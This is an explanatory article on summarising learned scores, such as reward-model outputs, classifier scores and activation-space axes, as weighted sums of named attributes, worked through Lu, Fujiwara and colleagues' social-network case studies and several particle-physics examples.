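# Composite variables: summarising a learned score as a weighted sum of named attributes

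## What a learned score is and why it is hard to read

A composite variable is a weighted sum of other variables. Lu, Fujiwara and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Multivariate Networks with Representation Learning and Composite Variable Construction*, give the example of on-base plus slugging (OPS) in baseball. OPS is the plain sum of two batting statistics, and analysts use it because it closely tracks the number of runs a team scores. Social scientists build indices and questionnaire scales similarly. More recently, researchers have also used composites to describe a number that a trained machine-learning model produces.

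A machine-learning model is a program with many adjustable values. A training procedure uses examples to set those values until the program's output fits the examples well, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. Many such models reduce each case they receive, such as a sentence, a photograph or a job application, to one number, called the learned score. An attribute is a measurable property of a case that has a name people understand, such as the length of a sentence or the age of an applicant. Here, a composite is a weighted sum of attributes built to track a learned score, and its faithfulness is how closely it tracks that score on a stated set of cases.

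### Three learned scores

Companies that build chatbots use reward models to stand in for human judges. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people would probably prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot further so that its responses get high numbers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten openly available reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tried every word and word fragment in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 items depending on the model. One small model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.562 and "felicity" 4.469.

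A classifier sorts cases into classes, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021) worked with a classifier for jets, the sprays of particles that fly out of a collision. It separates jets that come from a W boson from jets that come from light quarks and gluons. Physicists can move the threshold to allow more or fewer false alarms, depending on the experiment, so they need an explanation of the score itself.

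The third kind of score comes from inside a model. A neural network passes each case through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The intermediate lists, called internal features or activations, can have thousands of entries. A projection multiplies each entry by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, which gives each case a position along a line. Lu, Fujiwara and colleagues choose the coefficients by linear discriminant analysis, which separates two classes as far as possible while keeping each class tightly grouped. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used averages instead. They had three language models play 275 characters, such as a jester and an oracle, and recorded the average activations for each. Their axis runs from the average over the characters to the average when the model behaves as an ordinary assistant. The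 position of a response along this axis measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

The last step of a reward model is also a projection, which Nadaf (2026) writes in *reward-lens* as r = w·h + b, where r is the score, h is the final list of internal features (4,096 numbers in a typical medium-sized model), w is a list of coefficients and b is a constant. So a learned score is often already a weighted sum, but the features it sums have no names.

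### Why the number is hard to read

A reward of 4.5 has no unit. The ten reward models scored the same words, and their averages ranged from −30.4 to 16.6. These differences had little to do with quality. The model that averaged −30.4 was fifth in a public ranking of reward models, and a later version from the same developer averaged −9.3.

The usual training method explains part of this. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first response to the second:

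P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains that the data therefore fix the scores only up to an additive constant. Since people normally compare responses to the same prompt, this constant can also differ between prompts. NVIDIA warns users of its reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward that a higher score means a better response only among responses to the same prompt. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing each score with the probability that a new response to the same prompt would score lower. The result lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as a win rate, but it doesn't show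 which properties of the response produced it.

Differences between scores can also mislead. Nadaf measured the gap in score between the better and the worse response in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. On pairs that tested helpfulness, the average gap was 6.4 points in Skywork and 0.08 in ArmoRM. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 6.4 would imply near certainty about which response is better, and a gap of 0.08 would imply odds close to even. Yet on a curated set of test pairs, Skywork picked the better response 93.5% of the time and ArmoRM 94.2%. ArmoRM combines ratings on nineteen objectives, and its scores are on a different scale.

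Even the sign of a projection can be a matter of choice. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which cases vary most, but does not determine which end is positive. *Running modulates primate and rodent visual cortex differently*, a study of neurons in the visual system, therefore had to choose a sign, and defined positive as a rise in the average firing rate. A classifier's score can also be reversed without any loss, as long as everyone remembers which class each side of the threshold represents.

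Two axes with the same name may also measure different things. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues found that the main direction of variation among characters was nearly the same in their three models, but one model's third direction was almost unrelated to the third direction in the other two. They advise against assuming that the main direction will be an assistant axis in every model. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares axes built in 30 other languages with the English one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the language model Qwen3-32B, the similarity ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Two independent runs in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so noise probably doesn't explain Swahili's low similarity to English.

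The step from 1 to 2 on a learned score also need not mean the same as the step from 2 to 3. If every score is positive and someone squares them all, the gaps between cases change but their order does not, so the squared scores work exactly as well for picking the best of several responses. Sun and colleagues argue on these grounds that a reward model only needs to learn the true reward up to a monotonic transformation, meaning one that preserves order. Faucett and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, whose performance stays the same under any such transformation as long as the threshold changes with the scores.

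This freedom has a limit, because some training procedures maximise the average reward, and averages depend on spacing. A chatbot that always earns 5 has a higher average than one that earns 0 half the time and 9 the other half (5 versus 4.5). Squaring the rewards reverses the order (25 versus 40.5). Multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant is still harmless for these procedures. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a paper about predicting rewards from images, bases its training method on this known result.

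Fixing these problems with the scale would still not show what the score measures, because scores mix properties. In the experiment with one-word answers, Christian and colleagues asked for the greatest thing ever, and words with a positive emotional meaning scored higher, as they should. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, and in five of the ten models this held after controlling for emotional meaning. When they asked for the worst thing ever, it held in eight. How common a word is should not affect whether it is a good answer. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, see the main danger as being that nobody can confirm from the score alone whether a reward model has learned human values or accidental correlations in its training data. The mixture can also vary with the setting. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment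 Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a single judge's score accounted for 65% of the variance in reward in one training environment and 5% in another.

Equal scores can therefore arise for different reasons. The small model that scored "LOVE" highly gave the same score, −9.250, to "pathologist" and "blacks". Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful output has led reward models to give lower scores to words for groups of people, but that can hardly explain the score for "pathologist".

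### A weighted sum of things with names

A composite leaves the learned score as it is and describes it from outside:

c(x) = w₁·a₁(x) + … + wₖ·aₖ(x)

Here x is a case, a₁(x) to aₖ(x) are its values on k attributes, and w₁ to wₖ are the weights. Analysts normally standardise each attribute first, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of typical spread. A value of 1 then means one standard deviation above average, whether the attribute is length or age, so the weights become comparable. Analysts can standardise the score too. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, the standard deviation of the reward was 0.84 in one environment and 2.73 in another, so one raw point was about 1.2 standard deviations in the first and 0.4 in the second.

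Suppose a composite for a reward model is 0.6 × length + 0.3 × politeness − 0.2 × spelling errors, with each attribute standardised. A response that is two standard deviations above average in length, average in politeness, and one standard deviation above average in errors scores 1.2 + 0 − 0.2 = 1.0. Another that is half a standard deviation above average in length, two above in politeness, and half a standard deviation below in errors scores 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.0. The totals are the same, but here the terms show that the first response's score comes mainly from length and the second's mainly from politeness.

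The weights should make the composite follow the learned score as closely as possible. Lu, Fujiwara and colleagues mention three possible measures of this closeness: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation and mutual information.

Pearson's correlation, the usual kind, measures how close the points are to a straight line when two variables are plotted against each other. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, −1 for a perfect falling line, and 0 when there is no straight-line trend. Moving the score's zero point or changing its unit does not change the correlation, and reversing the score only changes the sign. This is convenient because the score's zero point, unit and direction are so arbitrary. Nonlinear changes to the scale, such as squaring the score, do change the correlation. Spearman's version uses ranks instead of values, so it is unaffected by any change that preserves order.

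Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the shape of the relation. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to responses of middling length and low scores to very short and very long ones. The correlation between length and score may be close to zero, even though anyone who knew the length could guess the score fairly well. The mutual information is above zero in this case, because it is zero only when the two variables are independent. It has no sign, so it cannot show whether more of an attribute goes with a higher or lower score.

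Neither linear correlation nor mutual information suits every purpose. Faucett and colleagues rejected linear correlation for their classifier because it is sensitive to transformations that leave every classification unchanged. They worried that two functions could share a great deal of mutual information and still have different boundaries between the classes. They preferred to measure how often two scores rank a pair of cases, one from each class, in the same order.

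### What a composite can and cannot describe

A composite summarises a learned score across all cases using a handful of named attributes with one weight each. SHAP, a widely used method for explaining single predictions, divides the score of one case among its attributes, and the shares can differ from case to case. A composite should match the learned score, including its mistakes, whereas a model trained directly on the true outcome, such as students' actual grades, is meant to predict that outcome correctly.

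A composite summarises a learned score using a short list of attributes named in advance, but it does not describe the model's internal computation. Zhang and colleagues tried to get closer to that computation by rebuilding the reward model so that its last step computes the score as a weighted sum over a very large set of internal features, only a small share of which are active for any one response. However, a language model names these features afterwards, by looking over the texts that activate them, and there are far too many for a person to keep in mind.

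Even an exact sum over a model's internal parts can mislead about what drives the score. Nadaf split the output of two reward models into the contributions of 64 internal components, then swapped each component's activity between a better and a worse response and measured how far the score moved. Ranking the components by contribution gave a different order from ranking them by how far their swaps moved the score, with an average rank correlation of −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. For one pair of responses, the component with the largest contribution was in Skywork's last layer, while the one whose swap moved the score most was in its first. Nadaf tested only three pairs per model, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they showed no sign that components with larger contributions had more influence. A composite of named attributes is further removed from the model's inner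 workings than Nadaf's components are, so it provides weaker grounds for claims about those workings.

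## The whole procedure in one case: explaining what a neural network learned about a social network

Lu, Fujiwara and colleagues built their composites for sociologists, and their workflow covers every step from choosing the data to reading the weights. They wanted to know which combinations of personal traits and friendship patterns go with an outcome such as good grades, so they trained a neural network to pick up such combinations and summarised what it had learned as a composite. They posted the paper in March 2023 and revised it that October. The latest version adds several checks, and Lu's 2026 dissertation, *ML-Assisted Visual Analytics for Reasoning Complex Networks*, compares the composites with single attributes.

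### Choosing the outcome and the candidate attributes

The main example concerns 1,886 senior college students in Taiwan who answered a survey and let researchers use their Facebook records. Two students are linked if one liked or commented on the other's post, or if a post tagged them, which gives 64,156 links. The survey adds 226 attributes for each student, covering personality, mood and school life.

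The analyst first picks one outcome and a set of candidate attributes. Here the outcome is a student's average grade level over the past three years, on a four-level scale. Lu and colleagues kept 14 survey attributes and added three measures of a student's position in the friendship network. Degree is the number of links a student has. Eigenvector centrality also considers how well connected the student's contacts are, so a link to someone with 100 links counts more than a link to someone with one. Betweenness counts the shortest paths between other students that pass through the student.

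A program called DeepGL then summarised these 17 attributes over each student's direct contacts, for example by taking the mean or the minimum, and dropped summaries that were nearly redundant. That left 85 candidate attributes, including the happiness of a student's least happy friend.

### Getting a one-dimensional score

The neural network learns to tell the 138 students in the lowest grade group from the 648 in the highest. Lu and colleagues left the other 1,100 students out of the training because they worried that a model trained to predict everyone's grades might mostly learn to fit the middle of the range. The learned score therefore describes a contrast between extremes, and an explanation of it may not hold for average students.

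The network has three hidden layers with 128, 64 and 64 units, and the last layer gives 64 internal features per student. Its accuracy was 100%, though putting every student in the top group would already have reached 82%. A perfect result usually means a model has fitted noise in its training data. Lu and colleagues accept some of this overfitting because they expect the next step to reduce it.

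That step is linear discriminant analysis, which turns the 64 features into one number by projecting them onto a line. It picks the direction v that makes this ratio as large as possible:

J(v) = (m₁ − m₀)² / (s₀² + s₁²)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the averages of the two classes along the line, and s₀² and s₁² measure the spread within each class.

This direction comes directly from a formula, so it is fast to compute. Lu and colleagues use a regularised version, which restrains the coefficients when there are few cases relative to the number of features. The analyst can change the strength of the restraint without retraining the neural network. Accuracy was still 98% with only each case's position along this direction, which is a single number.

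They also tried two shortcuts. The first used the neural network's final output as the score, but most students scored close to 0 or 1, which left little variation for a composite to match. The second applied linear discriminant analysis directly to the attributes, without a neural network, and the two groups overlapped more.

A statistician who reviewed the work asked why the researchers didn't give the neural network a linear last layer. They answered that this would amount to regression, which they wanted to avoid. That isn't entirely convincing, because an ordinary classifier already computes a weighted sum before squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1, and that sum would also spread the students out. The better argument for their method is the practical one that it has a single best solution and the analyst can tune it separately.

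The first version of the paper gave little evidence that the score would generalise to new students. For the latest version, Lu and colleagues trained the model on 616 of the 786 students and plotted the scores of the remaining 170. The groups were less clearly separated, but many of the low-grade students still fell on the expected side. Lu and colleagues judged this by eye, so it is weak evidence that the score reflects a general pattern. The correlations they report for their composites come from the same students they used to fit the weights.

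### Picking attributes and fitting the weights

Lu and colleagues find candidate attributes for the composite by applying SHAP to the neural network and the discriminant step together. They average the absolute value of each attribute's contribution to the score over all students and rank the 85 attributes by this average. For grades, the top five were openness, conscientiousness, internet addiction, the happiness of the least happy friend, and extraversion.

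The analyst picks attributes from this list by hand, typically two to five. The method has no penalty for extra attributes and no rule for when to stop adding them. The analyst can also build and compare several composites, and can leave out a highly ranked attribute that makes no sense.

The program then looks for the weights that give the highest correlation between the composite and the learned score. The analyst chooses Pearson's or Spearman's correlation. The program does not maximise mutual information, which appears in the latest version only as a possible extension.

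For Pearson's correlation, ordinary linear regression finds the best weights in one step. Spearman's is harder to maximise because it depends only on ranks. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves every student's rank the same, so the correlation stays constant until two students swap places, and then it jumps. Methods that follow a slope uphill therefore have no slope to use here. Lu and colleagues use COBYLA, which doesn't need one. It starts from the weights that are best for Pearson's correlation and tries a few settings. It then fits a linear approximation to the results, takes a limited step uphill on that approximation, and repeats with smaller steps.

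For grades, with all attributes standardised and Spearman's correlation as the target, the result was:

c = −0.4 × openness + 0.7 × conscientiousness − 0.3 × internet addiction + 0.3 × happiness of least happy friend + 0.3 × extraversion

Correlation does not depend on units, so the overall size of the weights is a convention. In each published composite whose weights appear here, the squared weights sum to roughly 1. A weight of 0.7 is therefore not comparable between a composite of two attributes and one of five.

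The composite had a correlation of 0.300 with the learned score. The best single attribute, conscientiousness, had 0.237.

Extraversion has a weight of 0.3 in the composite, even though its own correlation with the score was only 0.026. Without it, the composite's correlation fell from 0.300 to 0.289. Most of its value seems to come from its pairing with openness. Openness alone had a correlation of −0.147, while −0.9 × openness + 0.4 × extraversion reached 0.170. Lu and colleagues conclude that the score depends on the difference between the two traits, with open but introverted students placed towards the low-grade end. They argue for ranking attributes by SHAP because an analyst who picked them by their individual correlations would have dropped extraversion. However, the gains are small, and nobody has checked them on held-out students.

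The published correlation between internet addiction and the score is +0.134, but internet addiction has a negative weight, and the SHAP plots show it lowering the score. Lu gives its correlation with the actual grade group as −0.24, so the published +0.134 is most likely missing a minus sign. The SHAP plots also show that the negative effect of internet addiction is clearest among students with low grades, which a single weight cannot express.

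### Inspecting the result

Lu and colleagues plot each student's learned score on the horizontal axis and the composite on the vertical axis. With hundreds of students, coloured dots overlap and hide the trend. An ordinary density plot shows the trend but not whether the students have high or low grades. Lu and colleagues designed a two-class density scatterplot to show both. Darker colours mean more students, and the hue runs from red for low grades through purple to blue for high grades.

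The program estimates the density of each class at every point p and sets the hue by the low-grade share:

g₀(p) = n₀f₀(p) / (n₀f₀(p) + n₁f₁(p))

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two classes, and f₀ and f₁ are their densities. The sizes matter when the classes are unequal. Where the two densities are the same, the formula gives a low-grade share of 18%, because only 138 students have low grades and 648 have high ones. The analyst can drop the sizes from the formula, which changes the share at that point to 50%.

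The analyst can also draw a loop around some points to see where those students are in the friendship network and how their other attributes differ. Lu and colleagues did this to learn why the measures of network position had ranked so low for grades, since they expected extraverts to have more friends. They selected the students who combined openness with introversion, and then the highly extraverted ones, but neither group had a clear position in the network. The groups did differ from the other students in neuroticism, but adding it to the composite did not improve the correlation, so they left it out.

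Much of this procedure depends on the analyst's judgement: which attributes to start with, where to split the outcome into two classes, how large to make the neural network, how strongly to regularise, which attributes to put in the composite and which correlation to maximise. The analyst may change any of these after seeing the plot. Two careful analysts could therefore get different composites from the same data. The fitting step only ensures that each composite has good weights for the attributes its analyst chose.

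### Business and engineering students

The second case study uses the same students and 85 attributes, but the neural network separates 801 business students from 287 engineering students. Lu and colleagues compared every pair among six groups of majors and present this pair as an example. Accuracy was 100% before and after the discriminant step.

This time the measures of network position ranked high, and Lu and colleagues built a composite from them:

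c = 0.6 × eigenvector centrality + 0.3 × betweenness − 0.7 × degree

Its Spearman correlation with the learned score was 0.511, the highest for any composite in the paper. Eigenvector centrality and degree alone reached 0.460. Subtracting the number of links from eigenvector centrality leaves the part that comes from being linked to well-connected people. Lu and colleagues read this as a sign that engineering students' contacts are more concentrated on influential students.

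Eigenvector centrality alone had a correlation of −0.047 with the score. This figure is misleading because, as the plot shows, the engineering students fall into two groups, one with high centrality and one with low. Lu finds a correlation of 0.47 between centrality and the student's actual major, using a coefficient based on values instead of ranks. The two correlations have different targets, but the choice of coefficient probably explains much of the gap, because ranks don't reflect how far the high-centrality group is above everyone else.

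Lu and colleagues then trained the neural network to separate those two groups of engineering students. Many of the attributes in the SHAP ranking were minimums, such as the lowest conscientiousness or happiness among a student's friends. The students with high centrality also had more friends. Anyone with more friends is more likely to have at least one who is unhappy or careless, so these minimums partly reflect how many friends a student has.

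The first version of the paper pointed out this problem but did not fix it. The latest version removed the affected attributes and repeated the analysis. The friends of the high-centrality students now appeared less happy, less healthy and more addicted to Facebook, though they spent less time on the internet. The composite for grades still contains the happiness of the least happy friend, which is open to the same objection. The number of friends seemed to matter little for the grades score, so the problem may be milder there.

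### Which indirect contacts become direct

The third case study concerns 345 Taiwanese adults, each with a network of direct contacts and indirect ones (contacts of contacts). The outcome is the share of indirect contacts who became direct ones between January 2015 and June 2017. Lu and colleagues compared 56 people for whom this share was zero with 136 for whom it was at least 20%. The neural network's accuracy was 100%, which fell to 82% after the discriminant step. Always guessing the larger group would give 71%.

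The three top attributes were age, days of Facebook use, and the product of the two, which sociologists had already used in an earlier study of these data. The composite was:

c = 0.6 × (age × days) − 0.6 × days − 0.5 × age

Its Pearson correlation with the learned score was 0.282, compared with 0.123 for age, which had the highest correlation of the three attributes on their own. Adding gender and the number of times a person was tagged per month raised the correlation to 0.438.

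As a check, Lu and colleagues looked at the five most influential attributes in the earlier study, which had used a conventional statistical model. Gender, days of use, and the product of age and days also appear in the five-attribute composite. A fourth attribute, comments per month, resembles tags per month, and replacing tags with comments gave a correlation of 0.382. This is some evidence that the neural network picked up a real pattern, although both studies used the same data and two of the researchers had worked on both. Lu and colleagues also propose their three-attribute composite as a better variable than the product of age and days.

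The dissertation gives reasons to doubt this proposal. Lu tested how well each composite separates the two actual classes, rather than how well it follows the learned score. Lu balanced the class sizes for classification, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The table omits the signs of the correlations, and its last row uses the three-attribute composite.

| Case study | Correlation of composite with learned score | Correlation with actual class: best single attribute | Correlation with actual class: composite | Accuracy: best single attribute | Accuracy: composite |
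|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 0.300 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 64% | 67% |
| Majors | 0.511 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 67% | 74% |
| New contacts | 0.282 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 51% | 53% |

For new contacts, the composite is barely better than age alone, and a test for a difference between the two classes gave a p-value of 0.50, which is no evidence of a difference. Lu suggests that a weighted sum may be too simple here. The results for grades and majors are better, but the tests appear to use the same students as the fitting, which favours the composites over the untuned attributes.

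### What the experts thought, and how close is close enough

Lu and colleagues showed the workflow and the three case studies to five experts, three from sociology and two from statistical science, over a video call. All five thought the workflow would support a wide range of their analyses, and they were especially interested in the signs of the weights. One called the composites "much easier to understand" than the output of statistical models from earlier research. In the latest version, two experts also praised the scatterplot, and one said they had often lost time to misleading patterns in ordinary scatterplots.

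This evidence is encouraging but limited. The experts had all studied these datasets before, and one had collected them. They only watched a demonstration and gave opinions, so the session could not show whether analysts who use the tool reach correct conclusions. Lu and colleagues presented the work at IEEE VIS, a visualisation conference, in November 2025. They still list a full user study of the scatterplot as future work.

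One expert warned that students who agreed to share their Facebook data tended to be more addicted to the internet than others, which could distort the weight on internet addiction. Another suggested better input attributes, and Lu and colleagues changed the case studies accordingly. A third asked what happens if one attribute dominates or if the learned score does not separate the classes. Lu and colleagues replied that the analyst would see either problem in the plots and could then remove the attribute, add others, choose more extreme classes or improve the neural network.

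They also acknowledge some limits of the method. The scatterplot handles only two classes. The composite is a weighted sum, so it can include a product such as age × days only if someone has supplied that product as an attribute. Letting the program search for products and logarithms would make the optimisation much harder, so they suggest that analysts could specify part of the formula instead.

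They don't regard the low correlations as a failure. They want a Spearman correlation of at least about 0.2, but don't need one of 0.7. They argue that if a weighted sum of a few attributes could follow the score that closely, a simple linear method could have replaced the neural network.

This makes sense for a sociologist who is looking for interesting combinations of attributes and can test them later by other means. It is less helpful for someone who has to explain an existing model, such as a reward model in use at a company. That person needs to know what the score mostly measures, so a close match with a simple sum would help. The composite for grades points to some attributes that go with the learned score, but its rank correlation of 0.300 means that it accounts for only 9% of the variance in the students' ranks on that score.

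## Choosing the score, the cases and the candidate attributes

### The score

A classifier usually offers two numbers that an analyst could explain. The last layer computes a raw value s, which can be any number, and a final formula squeezes it into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

The probability and the raw value put cases in the same order but space them differently. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to raw values of about 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. The last two cases differ by only 0.009 in probability, but their raw values are about as far apart as those of the first two. A composite fitted to the probability therefore mostly describes what moves cases through the middle of the range. One fitted to the raw value also has to fit differences among cases that the model already classifies with near certainty.

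Whether to keep the raw scores or only their order depends on how people use them. If a training procedure maximises the average reward, the spacing between scores matters, so the analyst should keep the raw values. If people only set a threshold or pick the highest-scoring case, the order is enough. Reward model scores are only comparable between responses to the same prompt, so the analyst should also subtract each prompt's average from the scores and the attributes to remove differences between prompts.

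When only order matters, an analyst can compare scores by how they order pairs of cases. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a classifier correctly orders two random cases, one from each class. It measures the classifier's accuracy across all thresholds, and its name refers to a plot of correct detections against false alarms. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

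Faucett and colleagues introduced a related measure, average decision ordering (ADO), which compares two scores with each other instead of with the truth. For scores f and g and a pair of cases x and x′, the decision ordering is:

DO = 1 if (f(x) − f(x′)) × (g(x) − g(x′)) ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

ADO is the average of DO over pairs with one case from each class. It is 1 if the two scores order every pair the same way and 0.5 if their orderings are unrelated. Reversing a score loses no information, so an ADO below 0.5 is replaced by 1 − ADO.

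Two scores can be equally accurate and still order some pairs of jets differently. Suppose there are three W jets (A, B and C) and two background jets (D and E), which makes six pairs of one W jet and one background jet. One score's only mistake is to rank C below D, and another's is to rank B below D. Both have an AUC of 5/6, or 0.83, but they order two of the six pairs differently, so their ADO is 4/6, or 0.67.

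ADO compares only pairs from different classes, which suits a classifier. A reward has no classes, so an analyst would compare all pairs, as in Kendall's rank correlation.

### The cases

A composite describes the score only on cases like those in the sample. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows the same limit for a different kind of simplification, a jet classifier reduced to part of its network. On jets with few particles, the reduced network had an AUC of 0.991, against 0.997 for the full one. On jets with many particles, the AUC was 0.873 against 0.943, so a test on only the first kind of jet would have made the reduced network look almost as good as the full one.

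The best attributes can also change with the population. Muons are heavier relatives of electrons. Physicists want to distinguish muons produced by the decay of a heavy particle, such as the Z boson, from muons produced inside jets. The usual attribute is isolation, which measures how much other activity surrounds the muon. *Learning to Isolate Muons in Data* (Witkowski, Nachman and Whiteson, 2023) used real collisions from the CMS experiment at CERN, where the origins of individual muons are unknown. A network was trained to distinguish two samples, in which 98.9% and 56.0% of the muons came from heavy particles. If each type of muon looks the same in both samples, the best classifier for telling the samples apart is also the best for telling the types apart.

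Witkowski and colleagues then looked for an attribute that would capture what the network used and isolation missed. One attribute chosen on the real data raised the AUC from 0.848 to 0.871. *Learning to Isolate Muons* (Collado, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used simulated muons to choose a set of four attributes and a set of five, which reached 0.868 and 0.865 on the real data. Witkowski and colleagues conclude that training on real data is important. However, the differences are small and could also be due to the muons' momenta, which were 10–15 GeV in the simulation and at least 25 GeV in the real data.

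Weighting the cases also changes the population that the composite describes. In simulations, the two classes often have different momenta only because of how researchers generated them. Collado and colleagues weighted their muons to remove this difference, so that the networks could not use it to tell the classes apart.

### Preparing the attributes

Ideally, attributes contain only information that the model also receives. Collado and colleagues calculated theirs from the same detector images they gave one of their networks. If the network does better than the attributes, the attributes must have lost some of the information in the images. An attribute from outside the model's input can track the score only if it correlates with something the model receives. For example, an applicant's age may track the score of a hiring model that receives only years of experience.

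The candidate attributes should not include any that are calculated from the score. A response's percentile among all rewards, or whether its reward passed a threshold, would match the score very well but explain nothing about it. The same problem can be harder to notice when a person rated the cases after seeing their scores, because the scores may have influenced the ratings.

Standardising makes the weights comparable, and it also affects the fit if the method penalises large weights. Ridge regression, for example, penalises the square of each weight. A distance in kilometres needs a weight 1,000 times as large as the same distance in metres, so its penalty is a million times as large. The analyst should calculate the averages and standard deviations from the fitting cases and use the same values for held-out cases.

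Some attributes are very skewed. If most responses have about 200 words and a few have 5,000, the long ones can dominate the fit. Taking the logarithm makes each doubling of length count equally. Attributes that can be zero first need an adjustment, such as adding 1.

Logarithms also let a weighted sum represent ratios. Physicists often identify W jets with the attribute D₂ = e₃ / e₂³, where e₂ and e₃ measure how energy is spread over pairs and triples of particles. The logarithm of D₂ is a weighted sum, log D₂ = log e₃ − 3 log e₂, although D₂ itself is not a weighted sum of e₂ and e₃. Faucett and colleagues warn that their search, which did not take logarithms of the candidate attributes, might miss such ratios unless someone adds them to the list.

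Near-duplicate attributes are also a problem, because the fit can divide the weight between them in many ways with hardly any effect on the weighted sum. The analyst can keep the one that is easier to explain, or standardise both and average them.

### Experts, language models and learned features

Experts can supply candidate attributes with clear definitions that others can check. Faucett and colleagues know of no way to automate this step and doubt that automating it would be desirable, because the choice of candidates determines what the result can mean.

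Experts who choose the attributes may overlook something. In *Learning to Identify Electrons*, Collado, Howard and colleagues (2020) combined seven standard attributes for separating electrons from jets and got an AUC of 0.945, compared with 0.972 for an image network. They point out that physicists had designed these attributes around the appearance of electrons and paid less attention to the structure of the jets that resemble them. *Dissecting flavor tagging with graph neural networks* (2026) finds that six standard jet attributes account for only about a third of what a network learns beyond the number of particles.

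A longer list of candidate attributes helps, but may not be enough to match a network's accuracy. *Top-philic Machine Learning* (2024), a review of methods for identifying top quarks, describes a study in which 136 expert attributes gave an accuracy of 86.90%, compared with 91.27% for the best network. Adding 31 attributes from a much larger family brought the accuracy to within 2% of that network's.

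Language models can rate any attribute that someone can describe in words, such as politeness. Zhang and colleagues object to reward models that need separate human ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, because the ratings are expensive and raters differ. Using a language model cuts the cost and applies the same instructions to every case, but its errors may be systematic. If it rates long responses as more polite, and the reward model also scores long responses higher, politeness will be given weight that should go to length. This risk is a particular concern when an AI judge rates both the attributes and the overall quality. It helps to hide the learned score from the annotating model, ask about one attribute at a time and compare a sample of its ratings with human ones.

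The third source is the model itself. The features in Zhang and colleagues' rebuilt reward model come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's internal features as a much longer list of learned features. They used 16 learned features per entry in the layer, so a layer with 4,096 entries has 65,536, with at most 192 active for any one response.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, set out how such features divide up a reward. The autoencoder approximates the internal features h as a sum of fixed directions dᵢ, each multiplied by the activity fᵢ of one learned feature. The reward is a projection of h with coefficients w, so it becomes:

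r ≈ (w·d₁)f₁ + (w·d₂)f₂ + … + constant

Each learned feature thus has a fixed weight, w·dᵢ. The approximation could lose the part of h that matters for the reward, so Beigi and colleagues penalise this when training the autoencoder. They assume they have no access to the original reward model, so they explain a substitute trained to distinguish a chatbot's responses before reward training from its responses afterwards. In their tests, the correlation between the substitute's scores and the original reward was at least 0.89.

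Learned features can reveal properties that nobody thought to list. They are also part of the computation, so researchers can change them and observe the effect. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one feature related to safety, rewards rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and stayed almost the same elsewhere. The new design did not make their reward model less accurate. It scored 73.6 on a standard benchmark, slightly above the best conventional model they compared it with.

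The main weakness is that a feature's name may not describe all the text that activates it. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to describe the features. It summarised one as concerning communication, privacy and ethics, and they list that feature under "Ethical considerations", but one of its three example texts is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another feature, listed as "Derogatory and offensive", is also active on a joke about a bartender and on advice to use aliases and move house often. GPT-4o's descriptions noted no significant deviations from the theme in either case. Someone reading the first feature's weight might think that the model rewards ethical reasoning when it partly rewards polite endings. Features that are rarely active may get no name.

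An attribute named in advance has a clear meaning, but the model may not use it. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger* partly tests whether a network uses such attributes by predicting them from its internal features. On held-out jets, the features at the first stage accounted for 88.1% of the variance in jet mass, and those one layer later for 97.4%. The network's features therefore contain information about mass, but this test cannot show that its score depends on mass.

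An analyst can also combine the two approaches by writing a definition based on the name of a promising learned feature and having people rate new cases by it. If the ratings correlate with the feature's activity, the name is probably accurate, and the analyst can add the ratings to the candidate list.

### Searching 7,545 candidates

Faucett and colleagues' jet study shows how a trained network can guide the search through a long list of candidate attributes. A W boson usually decays into two quarks, so its jet tends to have two clusters of energy, while background jets normally have one. The researchers simulated 5 million jets, half of each kind, and turned each into an image of 32 × 32 cells. A network trained on these images reached an AUC of 0.9531, compared with 0.9504 for six expert attributes, including mass. In every 10,000 pairs of one W jet and one background jet, the image network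 ordered 27 more correctly. This gap is small, but about nine times its estimated uncertainty.

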